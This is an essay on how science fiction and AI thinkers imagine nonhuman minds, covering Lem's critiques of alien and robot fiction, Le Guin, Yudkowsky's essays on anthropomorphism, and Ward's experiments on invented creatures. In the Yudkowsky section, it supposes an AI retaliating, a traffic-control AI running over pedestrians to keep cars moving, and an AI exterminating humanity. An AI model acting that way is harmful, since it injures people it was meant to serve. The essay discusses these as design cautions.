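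Lem made this complaint most polemically in "Science Fiction: A Hopeless Case – with Exceptions", published in German in 1972 and in English in 1973. He divides literature into an upper realm of serious work and a lower realm of commercial entertainment, and puts almost all science fiction in the lower one, though its admirers demand a place for it in the upper. His answer is effective against authors and critics who made such claims, but it doesn't apply to a cover artist such as Earle K. Bergey, who didn't make them.

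### Keeping the visitors unknown

An author has an easier task when humans travel to the aliens' planet, because the aliens don't need a reason to be there. In *Solaris*, Lem could make the ocean as strange as he liked. Aliens who come to Earth must have a motive for the trip, and he could think of only a few: to fight, to steal, to learn or to play. Humans do all of these things, so his solution was never to reveal the aliens' motive to the reader.

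Lem's main reason, ahead of suspense, was that he found visitors whose behaviour nobody could explain more disturbing than hostile ones. Officers at military academies learn to assume the worst about an enemy's intentions, but Lem did not consider hostility the worst case, since we would at least know what hostile aliens wanted.

Lem didn't think an author could write anything at all just because the aliens were mysterious. The visitors can't both want and not want to conquer Earth. They can believe they are helping us while we experience the help as harm, and Lem wanted authors to put serious thought into such misunderstandings. These conditions distinguish his unknown visitors from the conveniently incomprehensible aliens that Yudkowsky also rejects.

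*Roadside Picnic* came closest to what Lem had in mind. Something has landed or fallen on Earth in six places, but no one has seen a visitor. In the city of Harmont, some people went blind and others caught a kind of plague. The abandoned district, known as the Zone, is full of dangerous objects that nobody understands. Smugglers called stalkers enter at night to bring things out and sell them, and tourists come by bus. When a hairdresser moves away from Harmont, 90 percent of his customers die within a year, all from ordinary causes such as crime and traffic accidents.

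Lem pointed out that a physicist might explain even the hairdresser's customers, perhaps by some local disturbance in the constants behind normal probabilities, and still know nothing about the visitors. He thought the best puzzle for such a book was one whose solution left the aliens as obscure as before. He saw science as working in much the same way, since each discovery raises questions nobody had known to ask. He admired something similar in the American novelist Philip K. Dick, whose characters suffer disasters "for reasons which remain unascertainable to the end".

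Lem had some reservations about the Strugatskys' novel. In it, a scientist named Dr Pilman suggests that the objects are litter from a picnic and that humans are like the animals that creep out afterwards to sniff at it. Lem replied that urban areas cover less than one percent of the planet, so a landing in the middle of a city was probably no accident. He wrote that having a picnic beside an anthill is different from pouring petrol over it and setting it alight, which takes a deliberate effort to kill the ants rather than mere indifference to them.

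He then suggested that an unmanned probe carrying samples of an advanced technology broke into six pieces as it approached Earth, which would make the visitors neither callous nor cruel. The accident would explain why the objects still partly work and why one person can carry them. They would be deadly because the crash damaged them. If the senders had included a safety device in case of a crash, that would also explain why the Zone's dangers never cross its border. Lem imagined crates of food, medicine and insecticide falling on Samoa under faulty parachutes. The islanders might find poison in the chocolate and conclude that someone was trying to murder them.

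Lem offered this as the simplest hypothesis and didn't insist that it was true. But the senders he imagined sound like conscientious human engineers. They choose a gift, make it the right size for whoever will find it and take precautions against accidents, which he calls their duty. Lem hadn't broken his own rule for novelists, because he was arguing that the Strugatskys should have ruled this possibility out. Still, the purpose he proposed for the objects is one that a human aid agency might have had.

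The ending bothered Lem more. In it, a stalker named Redrick sacrifices a young man to reach a Golden Ball that is supposed to grant wishes. Lem saw this as a knight's quest for a treasure with a deadly guardian, and thought it turned the visitors back into monsters, although invisible ones. He drew two rules from this failure: the author must not seem to withhold facts that the characters would know, and must keep the facts balanced so that they don't favor any single explanation.

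An author who follows these rules will avoid giving the aliens a false human motive. But the rules give no reason to believe that real aliens would be strange, since visitors who never appear in the story might still be greedy colonists. To support that belief, Lem relied on scientists who had begun to suggest that intelligence could take many forms.

### From aliens to robots

Lem extended the charge to machines before he wrote about the Strugatskys. His essay "Robots in Science Fiction" appeared in German in November 1969 and in English two months later. The Australian fan editor Bruce Gillespie reprinted it in *SF Commentary 19* in 1971. The essay mainly criticizes Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey three built-in laws, the first of which is not to harm a human being. In older legends the artificial man was a demon. Lem thought Asimov had simply reversed the legend by having engineers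 build robots that could only be good, and that this gave a false picture of what such machines could be.

Lem found the same fault in Sheckley's aliens, an old idea reversed and presented as new. The robots are virtuous, unlike the invaders, but both belong to a world that is not neutral toward humans. Barnouw adds that Asimov's robots are too predictable to serve as models of how people behave, while Lem's machines keep producing surprising and sometimes crazy ideas.

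Lem's own robots are often very human. In *The Cyberiad*, a cycle of comic tales, the robot inventors Trurl and Klapaucius are vain and impatient. Trurl builds a thinking machine that insists two plus two is seven. He shouts at it and fiddles with its wires. It threatens him and finally breaks down, still croaking "seven". *Science Fiction as a Fairy Tale?* (2022) examines a related book, *Fables for Robots*, in which Lem turns fairy-tale magic into technology to draw attention to the wishes technology serves.

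So Lem wrote fairy tales about machines with human failings while attacking other people for doing much the same. He could defend himself with an example from the 1973 essay, in which a railway uses stuffed dragons instead of red lights to signal real danger. The principle is that an impossible creature is acceptable when the author uses it to say something about the real world. Lem applied it to Franz Kafka's story of a man who becomes an insect. It would excuse Trurl, who isn't a forecast about robots, but it would also excuse many of *Star Trek*'s aliens, since their makers used them to talk about race and war.

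In other books Lem tried to imagine machines without human motives. In *The Invincible* (1964), the crew of a spaceship lose a battle on a desert planet against clouds of tiny metal particles, which evolved from machines that earlier visitors left behind. The particles have little or no intelligence and don't hate humans, but they disable anything that disturbs them.

In *Golem XIV*, by contrast, the machine is more intelligent than humans. Lem published the first part in 1973 and the full version in 1981. The American military builds a series of increasingly powerful computers to plan its strategy, but the fourteenth loses interest in war and takes up philosophy. It moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists about evolution and the limits of the human mind. It has no personality of its own but can adopt one to talk to people. Golem believes that evolution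 shaped human feelings to benefit the genetic code. Golem did not evolve this way, so it feels neither loyalty to its builders nor resentment of them.

Golem does want to understand more and to increase its own intelligence, though, and this desire is suspiciously like Lem's own. In his introduction to *Microworlds*, Lem's agent Franz Rottensteiner describes him as full of curiosity about the unknown and says he thought fiction should lead the search for knowledge. Golem also talks very much like an essayist. Lem may have seen the problem, because he included a still more powerful computer, Honest Annie, that doesn't speak to humans at all. Her silence gives readers no evidence that she thinks like Lem, but it also means they can't learn much from her about nonhuman thought.

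The cognitive scientist Robin Zebrowski argues in *Artificial Instinct* that AI researchers would have done better to study Lem's robot stories than Asimov's laws. She values the stories mainly for Lem's insights into the people who build robots.

### What Lem had read

For a long time Lem knew almost nothing about the science fiction he later condemned. He liked to say he lived in Poland like Robinson Crusoe on his island. He read Jules Verne and Wells as a boy but, according to Rottensteiner's introduction to Lem's *Microworlds*, first encountered modern Western science fiction in the late 1950s, mostly in French translation.

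When Lem decided to write a study of science fiction, he had trouble finding books. Rottensteiner, an Austrian critic who edited a fan magazine and himself disliked most of the genre, began sending him whatever he considered interesting and drew his attention to Philip K. Dick, Cordwainer Smith, J. G. Ballard, C. M. Kornbluth and Philip José Farmer, among others. The study, *Fantastyka i futurologia*, came out in two volumes in 1970. Yamagata, its Japanese translator, says in his commentary that the German paperback runs to 1,200 pages. He also repeats the book's reputation as the work of someone who had read the existing science fiction exhaustively before calling it trash.

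Lem had therefore read a good deal, but much of it came through one friend, Rottensteiner, who shared his opinion. This probably didn't make the genre look worse than it was, since Rottensteiner chose books he thought worth reading. A bigger problem is that Lem's essay on *Roadside Picnic* condemns the American invasion story without naming an example, so readers can't check whether he described the stories fairly. Lem had also virtually given up on science fiction by 1984, according to Rottensteiner. Octavia Butler's *Dawn*, which has aliens whose motive follows from their biology, appeared three years later.

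In Lem's own first science fiction novel, *The Astronauts* (1951), an expedition to Venus discovers that the planet's inhabitants had planned to invade Earth and wipe out humanity but destroyed themselves in a war first. The Polish critic Jerzy Jarzębski, in *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary* (1977), sees these Venusians as a projection of human beings. Lem's later criticism may have been severe partly because he had made the same mistake.

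### Weinbaum's Martians and Asimov's three sexes

Stanley Weinbaum's "A Martian Odyssey", published in *Wonder Stories* in July 1934, is one of the best counterexamples to Lem's case, and it was more than forty years old when he wrote about the Strugatskys. In the story, a stranded explorer named Jarvis crosses Mars with a birdlike creature called Tweel, who picks up a few words of English, though Jarvis cannot understand Tweel's language. They come across a silicon animal that for an immense time has done nothing except excrete bricks and build pyramids around itself. They also meet barrel-shaped creatures that cart rubbish to a machine, where a wheel grinds it up. Sometimes one of the creatures goes under the wheel too, and Jarvis never learns why.

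Weinbaum also adapted the captive-woman plot. A tentacled predator on his Mars lures its victims by showing them whatever they most desire. Jarvis sees a woman he knows from home, but the monster has no interest in women and uses her image only to catch him.

The barrel creatures meet Lem's main demand, since nothing Jarvis sees them do makes their purpose any clearer. The planet's inhabitants certainly don't share a single culture. Tweel is a weaker counterexample to Lem's case. His body and way of reasoning are odd, but he stands by Jarvis in a fight like any loyal companion in an adventure story.

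Asimov's novel *The Gods Themselves* (1972) is a more direct counterexample to Lem's argument that an invasion would take more resources than it is worth, although it predates his essay. Its aliens live in a parallel universe where their suns are going out. They arrange an exchange of matter that gives both universes plentiful energy but will eventually make our Sun explode. The aliens urgently need the energy and can get it with little effort, without sending a fleet across space, and humans cooperate because they want the energy too.

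The aliens have very strange bodies. They absorb energy as food, can partly merge with one another and come in three sexes, which Asimov calls Rational, Emotional and Parental. Their feelings, however, would fit a family in an American suburb with little change. The Parental, Tritt, badly wants another child. The Rational, Odeen, is engrossed in his studies. The Emotional, Dua, is bored with what others expect of her and horrified to learn that her people are willing to destroy another world.

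Together, the two books show that American authors could give aliens a sensible motive and could also leave a motive unexplained. They don't refute Lem's claim, which was about the "overwhelming majority" of science fiction, and two exceptions in forty years might even seem to support it. Lem didn't count the stories, which would be necessary to settle the question.

### The honorary membership

The Science Fiction Writers of America made Lem an honorary member in 1973. George Zebrowski's *Lem Elected to Honorary Membership* (1973) announced this in the summer issue of the association's *Bulletin*. In February 1975 Lem published a scathing article on science fiction in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Excerpts reached American readers in translation, and in 1976 the association revoked his membership. Culture.pl's *Philip K. Dick* reports that 70 percent voted for the resolution.

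The official reason was technical. Members of the science fiction community recalled in a 1996 online discussion that the association stopped giving Lem a free membership once his American sales allowed him to pay for one, and that he refused to pay or to let another writer pay for him. Farber (1996) accepted that account but added that anger at Lem's opinions had started the process. Rottensteiner agreed, saying that nobody would have looked up the bylaws if Lem had been more polite.

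Dick, the one American whom Lem had singled out for praise, did not help him. He was convinced that "Lem" was the name of a communist committee. Ursula K. Le Guin, the author of *The Left Hand of Darkness* (1969), took Lem's side and turned down a Nebula Award from the association in protest.

### Le Guin's opposite complaint

Le Guin criticized American science fiction as harshly as Lem did, but for a different reason. *American SF and the Other* (Le Guin, 1975) begins with the low status of women in the genre, then turns to everyone else the genre treats as alien, including the poor and people of other races. In the old pulps, she says, the only good alien is a dead one. Later writers went to the other extreme and introduced wise beings who rescue Earth from its sins. She compares these beings to the "good woman" of the Victorian age, on a pedestal in a white nightgown.

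Lem had noticed the same swing from hostile aliens to kindly ones, and he agreed with Le Guin about galactic empires, which she traced to the British Empire of 1880. They disagreed about the cause, because Lem thought writers saw too much of themselves in the alien, while Le Guin thought they refused to see anything of themselves in it. She argued that people who declare someone wholly different from themselves may come to hate or worship that person, but either way they have turned a person into a thing, and the only relationship left is one of power.

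Le Guin's history of the genre is also more hopeful. She credits Weinbaum with inventing the sympathetic alien in America and says that Kornbluth, Theodore Sturgeon and Cordwainer Smith slowly led science fiction out of simple racism. Rottensteiner had recommended two of these authors, Kornbluth and Smith, to Lem. But Lem wanted a kind of strangeness that a sympathetic alien doesn't provide, so the writers Le Guin praised had not necessarily met his objection.

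An author can't easily satisfy both Lem and Le Guin. Readers will not see visitors as equals if the visitors never appear and nobody can discover their purposes, and such visitors may inspire the awe that Le Guin distrusted. Her remedy is to recognise a kinship with the alien. That is clearly right when the alien stands for women or the poor, because the kinship is real and the author has been denying it. Kinship with a creature from another planet would be a guess, and an author who guessed wrong would have written another alien that is really a human.

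## Yudkowsky's essays on monsters and funny suits

Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that people constantly assume that other minds resemble their own and rarely notice themselves doing it. He first argued this at length in *Creating Friendly AI*, a nearly book-length design for a machine that would act for the good of humanity. He published it in June 2001 through the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit. In one chapter, he tries to identify the features of thought unique to humans, especially those that people had mistakenly expected to find in AIs.

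In that chapter he called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists". Humans evolved some automatic assumptions about other minds that are accurate only when the other mind is human. Our ancestors never met any other kind of intelligent being, so we didn't evolve a way to turn these assumptions off. Almost everyone agrees in the abstract that an AI would be alien, he wrote, but a specific example still shocks them. His example was the question of what an AI would do if somebody punched it.

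### A punch on the nose

A human who gets punched usually punches back. Adrenaline rises and the hands form fists before the person has thought about it. Yudkowsky imagined a young AI with a body but no such reflex. At first it might notice only that a fist had bumped into its nose, and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew enough about people to realise that the punch was deliberate, it would see that the fist would follow if it moved. It could then try to block the next punch, talk the human out of throwing it, or find out why the human wanted to. It might also ask whether it should punch itself in the nose occasionally. Hitting the human would not be an obvious response. Yudkowsky compared it to changing your shirt because you heard a fire alarm, since the AI has no reason to want a damaged human.

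The AI might not even realise that someone was attacking it. In another example, a person who hates the AI that runs a city's traffic removes some of its memory. The AI notices that it now has too little memory to model the traffic properly, but it has no particular reason to think that the person meant to hurt *it*, rather than its memory chips or the traffic. Humans reach that conclusion at once because they are born thinking of themselves as players in a social game. An AI might have to work it out by comparing its situation with chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other.

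Retaliation can still be useful, because people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. An AI that understood this might adopt retaliation as an instrumental goal. The people Yudkowsky argued with then said that the AI would turn retaliation into an instinct, since instincts are faster. He replied that the extra speed matters much more to a brain than to a computer. The brain's parts work at about 200 steps a second, so a person in a fight has no time to reason and needs a ready-made response. A processor that performs two billion steps a second can work out each time why it should hit back. He guessed that an instinct would make its response between 0.01 and 1 percent faster. The instinct would also sometimes make the AI hit back when doing so defeated its own goals.

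He explained selfishness in a similar way. Natural selection worked mainly on individuals, so it gave each of our ancestors goals centred on themselves. An AI's goals would not be centred on itself unless someone designed them that way. Yudkowsky suggested that if you pointed at a young AI and said "Look at that!", it would turn round to see what was behind it. He meant this as a metaphor for the AI's values, which would not include its own welfare as a separate item. Resentment of the powerful also evolved, among ancestors for whom tribal politics helped decide who got food and mates. An AI might exterminate humanity, he wrote, but it wouldn't make a speech, as film villains do, about how humans had become obsolete like the dinosaurs.

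Some people told Yudkowsky that if programmers bred AIs by a kind of artificial evolution, the AIs would end up with human instincts. He answered that this would require human conditions too. He imagined four people competing to become chief of a tribe. The most successful is the one who sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others, because he can make grand promises without lying to people who are good at spotting liars. Selection for this sort of self-deception requires politics and faces that reveal what people believe, and nobody would reproduce all of those conditions by accident.

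In 2001 Yudkowsky took this as good news, because if selfishness has to be added, the builders of a friendly machine can leave it out instead of having to control it. But kindness has to be added too. He thought that any AI would cooperate with humans while it needed them, but would be loyal beyond that point only if programmers made it so. In a footnote he described a traffic-control AI that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It does this because it has no concept that running people over is bad, not because it is fanatical about traffic.

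The argument depends on where the AI's behaviour comes from. A complex instinct won't appear in a computer program by chance, but a machine could copy one from people. Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI to have read large archives of the internet, with perhaps millions of hints that humans punch back, and conceded in another footnote that a fairly stupid AI might find the idea in human literature. He added that such a machine might just as easily try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. He treated such copying as an oddity, but it matters much more for language models.

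### The torn dress

The monster and the woman first appear in a chapter that Yudkowsky (2006) drafted for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Oxford University Press published the chapter as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Yudkowsky was now more worried, and wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In his account, people who hear that something is intelligent put themselves in its place without meaning to. They then predict the behavior of a machine whose design they know nothing about, and may switch it on if they predict that it will be friendly.

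The chapter uses genetics to explain why this is so hard to notice. Suppose an organ needs ten genes to work, and each gene is present in half the population. If the genes are independent, only one individual in 1,024 will have all ten, so natural selection can hardly favor the organ. Complicated biological machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly every member of a species has the parts. Yudkowsky concluded that humans share the same basic emotions and take them for granted. Similarly, an anthropologist who finds a new tribe doesn't report that its members breathe air.

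On this view, the illustrator of the magazine cover assumed that the bug would respond to the woman as he did. Yudkowsky imagined suggesting to him that a male bug would surely prefer female bugs. The illustrator replies that the bug may start out liking hard shells, but that once it meets human women it will discover that their skin is much nicer, and will alter itself to prefer soft skin if its technology is good enough. Yudkowsky called this a "fallacy-at-one-remove". The illustrator no longer assumes that the bug likes women, but he now assumes that it would *want* to like them. A creature that likes shells has no reason to want that, and a longer argument would only give the illustrator more chances to make the same mistake.

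Yudkowsky wrote both sides of that conversation, so it isn't evidence about illustrators. In 2001 he complained of repeatedly having arguments about retaliation that closely resemble it. In those, too, the other person admitted that an AI would have no instinct to hit back, then argued that it would decide to give itself one. This is Yudkowsky's own report, but it at least concerns real people talking about machines.

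*Mind Projection Fallacy*, a short 2008 essay now on Read the Sequences, describes the artist's mistake more exactly. Yudkowsky borrows programming notation, in which a record of a person might contain the entries Woman.height and Woman.weight. He suggests that the brain stores attractiveness in the same way, as Woman.sexiness. That entry doesn't record who is looking, so the question "attractive to whom?" never comes up. His 2006 chapter gives another example, the phrase "mysterious phenomenon", in which the mystery seems to belong to the phenomenon even though it is only that somebody doesn't understand it.

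In *Illegal Aliens*, a comic novel that Yudkowsky mentions, humans land on a planet of intelligent insects and see a film advertisement in which a human carries off a bug wearing a delicate chiffon dress. The joke works because readers immediately see that no human would want the bug.

Yudkowsky's readers later applied the idea to a photograph of another dress, which some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. One said the dress reflects certain wavelengths of light but has no true colour, since colour also depends on the observer and the lighting. Another objected that photographers and designers routinely measure colour with instruments. A third thought the two were using "colour" to mean different things, the light coming from the dress and the experience of seeing it. An instrument can measure the light, as a ruler can measure a woman's height, but nobody has an instrument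 that measures her attractiveness without relying on some observer's taste.

The mind projection fallacy is harder to apply to other cases than to the magazine cover. *Examples of the Mind Projection Fallacy?* reports a discussion in which people could think of only two examples, probability and taste, counting attractiveness as a matter of taste. Yudkowsky had also listed Immanuel Kant's claim that space is flat, but a reader replied that Kant said explicitly that he was describing how the mind experiences the world.

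Another reader noticed that Yudkowsky had conflated two mistakes, believing that all minds are alike and confusing feelings with properties of objects. A person can make the first without the second. A person can also be right that an object has some property but wrong to expect an alien to perceive it, since aliens may miss it just as humans miss ultraviolet light. Either mistake could lead an artist to paint a lustful insect, but the painting wouldn't show which one he had made, or whether he had made either.

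### What the monster was for

The first commenter on the essay on LessWrong, a discussion site, makes the most obvious objection, that the cover reflects what human readers find sexy, not the monster's taste. Another reader pointed out that the monsters rarely carry off cows, because we wouldn't worry much about a cow, whatever the monster thought of it. He made an exception for King Kong, who plainly does want the woman. Somebody else suggested that the monsters stand in for men from another tribe, who really have killed and abducted people.

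The history of the magazines supports these readers' view. The publisher wanted Earle Bergey's covers to attract young men, which would also explain why the aliens on them never go after men in torn shirts.

Yudkowsky could say that even if the artist didn't make the mistake, the customers did, because they accepted the picture without asking what the monster wanted. At least one reader denied this, saying he had never supposed that the alien took the woman for her looks. He thought it was just a tragic accident that he found the alien's victim beautiful. Other customers may have made the mistake or may not have cared, but nobody asked them at the time.

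Readers raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's other essay on aliens, *Humans in Funny Suits*. It ends by calling humanlike aliens a great failure of imagination, and its worst example is the *Star Trek* episode where aliens independently wrote the preamble to the United States Constitution. One commenter compared this complaint to criticising a soap opera for bringing back a dead character's actor as a long-lost twin, since the writers knew it was implausible and did it anyway. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, a reader called OrphanWilde said that Yudkowsky had himself failed to imagine what science fiction is for, which in this case was to tell stories about humanity.

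The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that writers may know they can't create a real alien and choose instead to write "hypothetical humans", who differ from us in one or two ways the author wants to explore. His example was the three-sexed family in Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*. On this view, the family's suburban feelings are deliberate, because a reader can see what a third sex changes only if most other things stay the same. Another commenter recalled that the makers of *Babylon 5* had planned for an actress to play a male alien who would later become female, but everyone hated the idea and they dropped it.

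These are good reasons to write humanlike aliens, so a humanlike alien is weak evidence of what its author believed. But authors may still project. Gene Roddenberry, for example, wasn't writing for an audience in his memo about the law of progress on other planets.

One reader defended Yudkowsky on different grounds. He said the people on the site were there to learn to think more clearly, not to review television, and that science fiction was useful for showing them what this bias looks like, though not why it matters. That is probably the best defence of the essays, but it means giving up the claim to know what the cover artists were thinking.

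### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky had already warned against drawing conclusions from science fiction. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that more than half the time he tried to talk about advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a reference to *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

Yudkowsky's first objection was that storytellers choose events because they are interesting. He quoted Bostrom's remark that humanity suddenly going extinct without warning may be more likely than a heroic victory over robots, but nobody makes films about it because it would be dull to watch. Storytellers also have to commit to specific details. Yudkowsky parodied more honest fiction, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus found at Stonehenge with 45 percent.

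A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* is one of an enormous number of possible futures. Yudkowsky measured the evidence needed to single out one future in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. He estimated that the future in *The Matrix* would require nearly 100 bits, and that someone who begins by asking whether it will come true has skipped gathering almost all of that evidence.

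Yudkowsky thought that people talk about the *Terminator* films as though their nuclear war had happened on another planet rather like Earth, and ask whether history will repeat itself. He didn't think they literally believe the films, since nobody hid in a shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the war in the series. He once caught himself treating fiction this way. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, to show that Vinge didn't expect brain implants to increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware and was crippled, then realised that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

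Yudkowsky's use of bug-eyed monsters to discuss AI doesn't break his own rule against treating fiction as evidence about the real world. He uses the magazine covers as evidence about human imagination, which the rule allows because the artists really existed. He would break it if he argued that real machines will be strange because fictional aliens are implausible. A film-maker who gives a robot human anger for the sake of the plot hasn't shown whether real robots will be angry. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AIs to lack human drives come from evolutionary biology, and he had given most of them in 2001 without mentioning the covers.

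The rule conflicts with his account of those artists. After his mistake about Blumenthal, he decided that he could properly say only that Vinge *chose* to depict the character as crippled, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with what Vinge expected to happen. The same caution should apply to a magazine cover. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky writes that it "would seem" that the artist believed an alien would desire human women, and doesn't consider that the artist might have painted the woman to appeal to customers. The readers who made that objection were applying to Bergey the caution Yudkowsky had adopted for Vinge.

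### Predicting a mind by imitating it

*Humans in Funny Suits*, first published on 30 July 2008, begins with a mock defence of the humanlike aliens in *Star Trek*. According to this defence, intelligent aliens must have two legs because they need their other limbs for hands. They must have noses because nobody would want to mate with something that had no face, and they must speak English because they could hardly build a civilisation if they spoke gibberish.

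Yudkowsky then turns to minds, starting with culture. To invent a culture unlike your own, you have to see your own as one special case among many. He thought living in China or Dubai for a year might help, but admitted he had never done it. In the 2012 discussion, a reader of Korean descent said that white North Americans tend to see themselves as plain vanilla and forget that vanilla is a flavour. He had played traditional Irish music for 23 years, and people found this more remarkable than when white musicians of Hungarian or Polish descent did the same.

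Seeing humanity as a special case is much harder, because people rely on empathic inference, using their own brains as models of other minds. The essay, as it appears on Read the Sequences, gives the example of a man who is furious with you and thinks you are godless scum. You can tell that he may try to hurt you without being angry yourself or agreeing with him. You give your own brain a faint version of his anger and beliefs, and see what it would do next. Your brain has the same machinery as his, so the prediction tends to be right even though you don't know how the machinery works.

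Because the method needs shared machinery, Yudkowsky expects it to fail for a mind built differently. You can allow for another person's beliefs and moods because your brain can take them on, but it can't take on an emotion it has no means of producing. Similarly, if someone tells you to imagine an alien from a universe with four spatial dimensions, you can understand the words but can't make your visual system see as the alien does.

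People find this failure hard to detect in themselves, because their brains will produce an answer anyway. Yudkowsky imagines an alien with no sense of humour watching the Marx Brothers. He suspects many people will want to insist that any intelligent being must have a sense of humour, and that the alien just needs better jokes. He compares them to tourists who speak English very loudly and slowly to foreigners. He also tells readers not to pity the alien, since they themselves have never "antled", a verb he made up for something humans can't do and therefore don't miss.

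The 2008 text, which Read the Sequences later shortened, also contains a slime monster. Readers can easily accept that it mates with other slime monsters, but Yudkowsky thinks they will find it harder to believe that it feels nothing when it sees a girl in a torn dress. He concludes that people can't stop anthropomorphising just by deciding to.

The essay reports no experiments. The 2006 chapter cites one, in which people described a computer called Uncomp as more humanlike than they said they believed it was. Otherwise the case for empathic inference rests on the complexity of the brain and on the fact that our ancestors had only human minds to predict. It's a plausible account of how people understand one another, but the method doesn't always work even among humans. An autistic woman wrote in the comments that throughout her childhood people thought she was nervous when she was only fidgeting,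 or that she didn't care about things that mattered a great deal to her. If small differences between human brains can cause such mistakes, larger differences should cause worse ones.

It may still be possible to predict a nonhuman mind. Yudkowsky's example of something truly alien is natural selection, which designs complicated machines without thoughts or feelings. Biologists once tried to predict it by asking what they would do in its place, and produced a lot of nonsense. From the 1960s they did much better with mathematics and experiments. Empathy may also work for some parts of an alien mind. One reader thought that if aliens became angry at freeloaders for much the same reasons and in much the same way as humans, we might as well call it anger.

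An economist among the readers said that telling people to beware of assuming aliens are like them is very weak advice, because they need to know when they are likely to be wrong. Warning someone not to trust their judgement, the economist argued, is much less useful than warning them not to trust it when drunk. Yudkowsky's theory suggests that empathy will mislead us about a mind to the extent that its machinery differs from ours. To apply this to AI, we would need to know how different its machinery will be. Another commenter asked in 2008 how alien an intelligence would really be if it "grew up" in our culture and had to get along with us, but Yudkowsky doesn't answer this in the essays.

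### Yudkowsky and Lem

Stanisław Lem had also accused science fiction writers of projection. He thought American authors had filled the universe with their own fears and with nineteenth-century politics, which a calmer or better-read author might have avoided. In Yudkowsky's account, the artist's brain misleads him by working as it evolved to, and it would do so even if he were calm and well read. Lem came close to this view when he wrote that people must start from human concepts because they have no others.

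Both writers also thought that humans might die without anyone hating them. Lem preferred visitors whose litter accidentally kills people to invaders who enjoy killing. Yudkowsky's traffic controller runs over pedestrians without ill will.

Lem's rules for authors exclude conveniently incomprehensible aliens, and Yudkowsky dismisses them too, although the two writers' advice seems to conflict. Lem recommended mystery, while Yudkowsky says that the true test of a science fiction writer is the ability to create real aliens.

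Yudkowsky and Lem differ over whether readers should ever understand the alien. Yudkowsky recommends *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974) by Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle, in which aliens die if they go too long without becoming pregnant. Once readers learn this, they can understand why the aliens' civilisation keeps outgrowing its planet and collapsing. Lem would probably have thought the explanation made the aliens less alien. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw problems with both approaches. He wrote that aliens who make no sense are all basically the same alien, while those who follow some unfamiliar logic are puzzles for the reader to solve. He preferred aliens who make more and more sense as a story goes on but never become completely clear.

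The two men also used the critique for different purposes. A novelist can leave a mind unexplained, and Lem doubted that people could fully understand even one another. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Lem, Stanisław*, these doubts are so strong in his novel *His Master's Voice* (1968) that they threaten to turn it into a series of lectures. Yudkowsky was writing for people who might build a mind and would need to understand it. In the 2006 chapter, he compares them to civil engineers, who only have to design one bridge that they understand well enough to be sure it will hold a 30-ton truck, without being able to predict whether every possible structure would.

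Yudkowsky names several influences in *Humans in Funny Suits*, besides the fans' phrase in its title. He praises Jack Vance and suggests that newcomers start with *City of the Chasch*. He also cites a low opinion of the *Star Trek* episode about the Constitution, which he thinks came from the novelist Orson Scott Card.

Yudkowsky doesn't mention Lem there, or in his other discussions of the torn dress. The reading list at the end of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) includes *The Cyberiad*, with the comment "Very strange humor", so he knew some of Lem's fiction by then. The list doesn't include Lem's essays, although *Microworlds* had been available in English since 1984. A reader brought up Lem's novels *Solaris* and *Eden* in the comments on *Humans in Funny Suits*.

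Other people interested in the future of AI seem to have known even less about Lem. In *The Book No One Read* (Nautilus, 2014), Lee Billings recalls attending the 2007 Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where he talked to Yudkowsky about the danger that artificial minds might destroy the planet. At night in his motel, Billings was reading excerpts from Lem's *Summa Technologiae*, a study of future technology from the early 1960s. It dealt with many of the subjects he had heard about during the day, but very few of the people he asked knew the book or had heard much about Lem. He doesn't say whether he asked Yudkowsky.

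There is therefore no good reason to think that Yudkowsky took his critique from Lem. Their critiques are parallel and share an older source. Fans were complaining about bug-eyed monsters in 1939, when Lem was a teenager in Lwów and forty years before Yudkowsky was born.

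## Experiments on how people imagine other minds

Psychologists have asked hundreds of students to invent animals for another planet, and most of the invented animals resemble animals on Earth. The American psychologist Thomas Ward published the first of these experiments in 1994. In the usual version, students imagine a planet very different from Earth, draw an animal that lives there and label its parts. Ward used the term "structured imagination" for people's tendency to build new ideas from the categories they already have.

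In one run of the task, with 71 students, 99 percent drew a creature with at least one ordinary sense organ, such as an eye or ear. The creatures had arms, legs, wings or fins in 97 percent of cases and matching left and right sides in 91 percent. The students then wrote down what influenced them. Nearly two thirds named a particular Earth animal, and independent judges rated these students' creatures less original than the others. Fewer than one in five statements mentioned influences such as science fiction.

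Students started from humans more often than from any other animal. Twelve of the 71 said they had done so, although only one person in a separate group of 30 had thought of humans when listing animals. Another of Ward's experiments may explain this, because students gave their creatures more humanlike bodies when the instructions said that the creature was intelligent, was emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs. An illustrator who needs an intelligent alien may therefore drift towards a human shape even when make-up costs are not a constraint.

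Copying also plays a part. When experimenters first showed students sample creatures, the students' own inventions tended to share the samples' features, even when the instructions asked for something very different. Pulp artists saw one another's covers every month, so the same thing could have happened to them. That would help explain why bug-eyed monsters looked so alike, whatever the artists believed about other planets.

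### Asking for something wildly different

Ward and Sifonis (1997), in *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, tested whether better instructions would produce stranger aliens. They divided 105 college students into three groups. One group simply invented alien animals, while another had to make them as wildly different from Earth animals as possible. Both groups were equally likely to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and limbs. The students trying to be different mostly changed the details, for instance by adding eyes or legs.

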